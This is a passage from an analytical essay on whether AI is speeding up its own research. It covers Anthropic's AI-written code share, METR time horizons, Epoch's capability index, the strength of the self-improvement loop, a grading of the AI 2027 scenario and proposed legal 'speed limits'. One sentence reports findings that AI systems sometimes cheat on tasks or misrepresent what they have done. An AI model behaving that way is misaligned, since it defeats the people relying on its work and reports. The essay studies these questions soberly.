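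### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also rates how much of its AI research and development is "led" by AI, with people supervising only at a high level. That share was under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, though Chan and colleagues date the 1 per cent figure to March. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model could rate work like its own too generously, and no outsider has checked the ratings against human ones.

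Even if the ratings are correct, the share of the work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly, the rest would still take as long as before, and the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to do half the work instantly.

The share can also rise without saving anyone any work. If researchers still do their usual 100 tasks and AI systems do 35 extra ones that nobody would have bothered with, the AI share is 26 per cent. The company's gain depends on whether those 35 tasks were worth doing. A few of them might be brilliant, and then the share would understate what AI contributed.

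Two readings, 1 per cent in March and 26 per cent in August, do not determine a curve. The table extends the rise in three ways.

| Assumption | When the AI share would reach 90 per cent |
|---|---|
| The share keeps multiplying at the same rate | October 2026 |
| The share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent | January 2027 |
| The share keeps rising by 5 percentage points a month | September 2027 |

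The first assumption would take the share past 100 per cent soon afterwards, so it must fail. The other two fit the data perfectly, as any curve with two adjustable numbers would.

Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety problem, and that one automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review. The paper was for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. They also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

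Ramez Naam, a technology writer, gave such failures more weight in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He read OpenAI's chart of its models' results on real research tasks as flat. The chart should show improvement if AI systems were quickly becoming better researchers. It is better evidence than a count of lines of code because it covers the kind of work a self-improvement loop needs. But the tasks come from one company, and the unsolved tasks may be much harder than the solved ones, so a flat line could precede either a long plateau or a sudden rise.

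### METR's time horizon

METR estimates how long a task an AI system can handle by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the same tasks to the system. The system's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a time horizon of 16 hours may take only a few minutes to attempt a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours.

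The table shows METR's figures beside the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests.

| System | Date | METR time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
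| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which limits the measure's usefulness for the most capable systems.

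From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but METR's January figures showed it doubling every 89 days since 2024. The horizon did start growing faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. If the seven-month trend had held, the best system 13 months later would have had a horizon of less than four hours, but its horizon was at least 16 hours.

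An accelerating loop should make the doubling time shrink repeatedly, as in Solomonoff's example, but so far it has shrunk only once. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put it at about four months, slightly longer than METR's 89 days. The methods differ (the institute used tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time), so these estimates are not good evidence of a slowdown, but they provide no evidence of further acceleration either.

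Chan and colleagues extrapolate the trend since 2024 and suggest that by mid-2028 AI systems will complete research tasks lasting several months. In the next table, the starting point is 16 hours in March 2026, and a working month is 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon in mid-2028 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | About 4 years of work |
| 4 months | About 10 months of work |
| 7 months | About 6 weeks of work |

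The forecast is more cautious than the trend it cites, which is sensible because a difference of one month in the doubling time changes the result almost fivefold. It also concerns tasks that a system succeeds at only half the time. A company using such a system would still have to check every four-month project and discard half of them, so it would not have automated its research.

### How a time horizon could become infinite

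An AI system's time horizon, like the number of tasks it completes per error, could become infinite without the system becoming infinitely intelligent. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance in each hour of work of making a mistake that ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 69-hour task is about one half, so its time horizon is about 69 hours. If engineers cut the hourly risk to 0.1 per cent, the horizon rises to about 693 hours. If the system learns to find and repair all its mistakes, its success rate stays above one half for tasks of any length, so its horizon is infinite.

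METR defines the length of a task by how long it takes a person, so a machine that could do everything a skilled person can do, and nothing more, would already have an infinite time horizon. Before that point the time horizon would rise faster and faster, and its graph would look like the approach to a mathematical singularity.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same progress

Progress appears much less dramatic on Epoch's index than on METR's. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. It has kept roughly that pace since, rising 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 a year.

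The two measures nevertheless agree. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon grew 61-fold, or about 18.5 per cent per point. At that rate, a rise of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles in a little over three months. For the same systems, one graph shows a straight line and the other an exponential, as with Elo ratings and winning odds in chess.

A change in the pace is more informative than the shape, because the shift in 2024 appears on both scales. But the loop can't have caused that shift, because human researchers did nearly all the work that sped AI up in 2024. AI systems wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code as late as January 2025, nine months after Epoch's date for the change.

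Amodei's claim about the summer of 2026 is harder to check. If the pace had doubled at the start of July, GPT-6 Astra would have gained fewer than three extra points by its release in early September, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation between models. Companies also use their best systems internally before releasing them, so he may have seen an acceleration that outsiders could not. His company, Anthropic, has reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Progress could still be 1.5 times as fast, but most people would expect "drastically faster" to mean more than that.

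### Whether the loop is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* breaks the loop into three links: how much extra research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI systems, and how much better AI systems add to research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of the three links. If it is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

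Cunningham and his co-authors calculate that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to keep its pace without more people or chips, because ideas get harder to find. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since companies introduced coding agents, though it has been rising. At 9 per cent, progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

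A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If the numbers of people and chips keep growing steadily, the same equations imply that a loop at three-fifths of the threshold eventually makes algorithms improve about 2.5 times as fast as they would with no loop, and a loop at nine-tenths makes them improve ten times as fast. A finding that AI research is not self-sustaining would therefore do little to address concerns about its speed.

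The estimate of 9 per cent depends on people's reports about their own work, which can be badly wrong. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time the tools save.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It depends partly on how quickly algorithms improve, and the paper cites estimates for the whole development process that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. The higher estimate implies a growth rate about 1.8 times the lower one, and the threshold changes in inverse proportion, which is a proportionally larger difference than that between 9 and 15 per cent. Cunningham and his co-authors found no data on another input to the model, the amount of computing power companies use to run AI systems as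 researchers.

They also describe two ways a loop could start but fall short of expectations. AI might improve only the parts of the process that are easy to check, producing a "growth spurt" that ends when the other parts become the bottleneck. Or AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at anything else, in which case the loop would run at full speed with no unusual change in the national accounts that Nordhaus examined.

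### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all the research. They use Jones's equation, in which progress would then accelerate if λ (the benefit of extra researchers) exceeded β (the growing difficulty of finding ideas). Averages from a study of three fields of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

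A serious weakness of this calculation is its λ of 1.40, since λ is at most 1 in Jones's equation. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, which is implausible. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, there is no acceleration. If β falls in proportion to λ, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The study's data are too imprecise to show which case is right. Its central estimates of λ/β lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three fields the range of plausible values extends well below 1.

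Chan and colleagues also note that the data come from years in which companies were adding chips very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more computing. That would make the estimates of λ/β too high. They could also be too low, because most leave out improvements that engineers make after a model's main training.

They also estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers. This assumes that the systems are as good as experts, need no more computing power than today's, and use all of OpenAI's capacity, leaving none for its customers.

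Those researchers would also need computers for their experiments, and how much computing they would need may be the most important open question about the loop. The limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion if testing an idea takes proportionally more computing as the largest models grow. Better software might be enough if small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. Nobody outside the companies has enough information to settle the question, and it isn't clear that anyone inside them does.

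### Grading *AI 2027*

Most claims about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research give no dates or quantities. An exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company month by month and states how much faster the company improves its algorithms with AI than it would with people alone.

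| Date in the scenario | What the company's AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help people with coding and research | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Match top experts at research engineering | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human programmers | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Outperform the best human AI researchers | 50 times |

In the scenario, superintelligence arrives by about the end of 2027. The scenario has a quantity, levels, dates and a mechanism, so it meets nearly all the conditions for a testable forecast. Some of the people who wrote it gave later median dates. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2028, the scenario will have failed, but their wider views might still hold.

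Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the measurable quantities had moved at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, the predicted top score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 85 per cent, but the leading systems scored about 75 per cent in August.

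If everything continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence around May 2029. The forecast would be wrong about the dates but right about nearly everything else. It is too early to give it that much credit, because its distinctive predictions are all for 2027. For 2025, the scenario contains only rapid, fairly ordinary progress, which many people who reject an intelligence explosion also expected.

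Anthropic has not found a sustained twofold acceleration, but this does not count against the scenario yet, because the scenario forecasts only a 1.5-fold acceleration at this stage. It will count against the scenario if Anthropic still finds no sustained twofold acceleration in the spring of 2027. Adjusting for the slower pace would delay that test by about a year, and the forecasters should say whether they accept the adjustment before they know the result.

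### A speed limit on the loop

Companies could also slow the loop on purpose, which would make forecasts harder to score. At the end of November 2026, Amodei called for laws that include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His wording implies that he didn't think full self-improvement had happened yet.

Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it for research on improving later models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

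The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's models will reach a dangerous level six generations after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

In Ord's terms, a compulsory wait sets a minimum generation time, which rules out a mathematical singularity as long as everyone obeys it. But a 14-day minimum still allows 26 generations a year. If each generation doubled the capability of the last, capability would grow by a factor of 67 million in a year. A 90-day minimum would allow only four generations, and the factor would be 16. Neither wait makes much difference today, because the largest training runs already take three months or more. Older models can also continue the research during the wait.

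If the loop fails to take off while such limits are in force, believers can say, perhaps correctly, that the limits prevented it. To keep their forecasts testable, they would have to state how fast they expect progress to be both with and without the limits.

### Predictions that have already failed

One of Amodei's own forecasts clearly missed its deadline. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within twelve. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's own figure was "over 80 per cent", and Anthropic could be expected to be ahead of other companies. He was still right about the direction, and closer than most people would have guessed at the time.

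Sceptics have made worse mistakes. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4, the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, is the method behind all the systems in this section, and systems built with it have improved at least as fast since then as before. Marcus's complaint that such systems are unreliable has held up much better, as the failures listed by Chan and colleagues show.

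Professional forecasters did no better than Marcus on one important question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.
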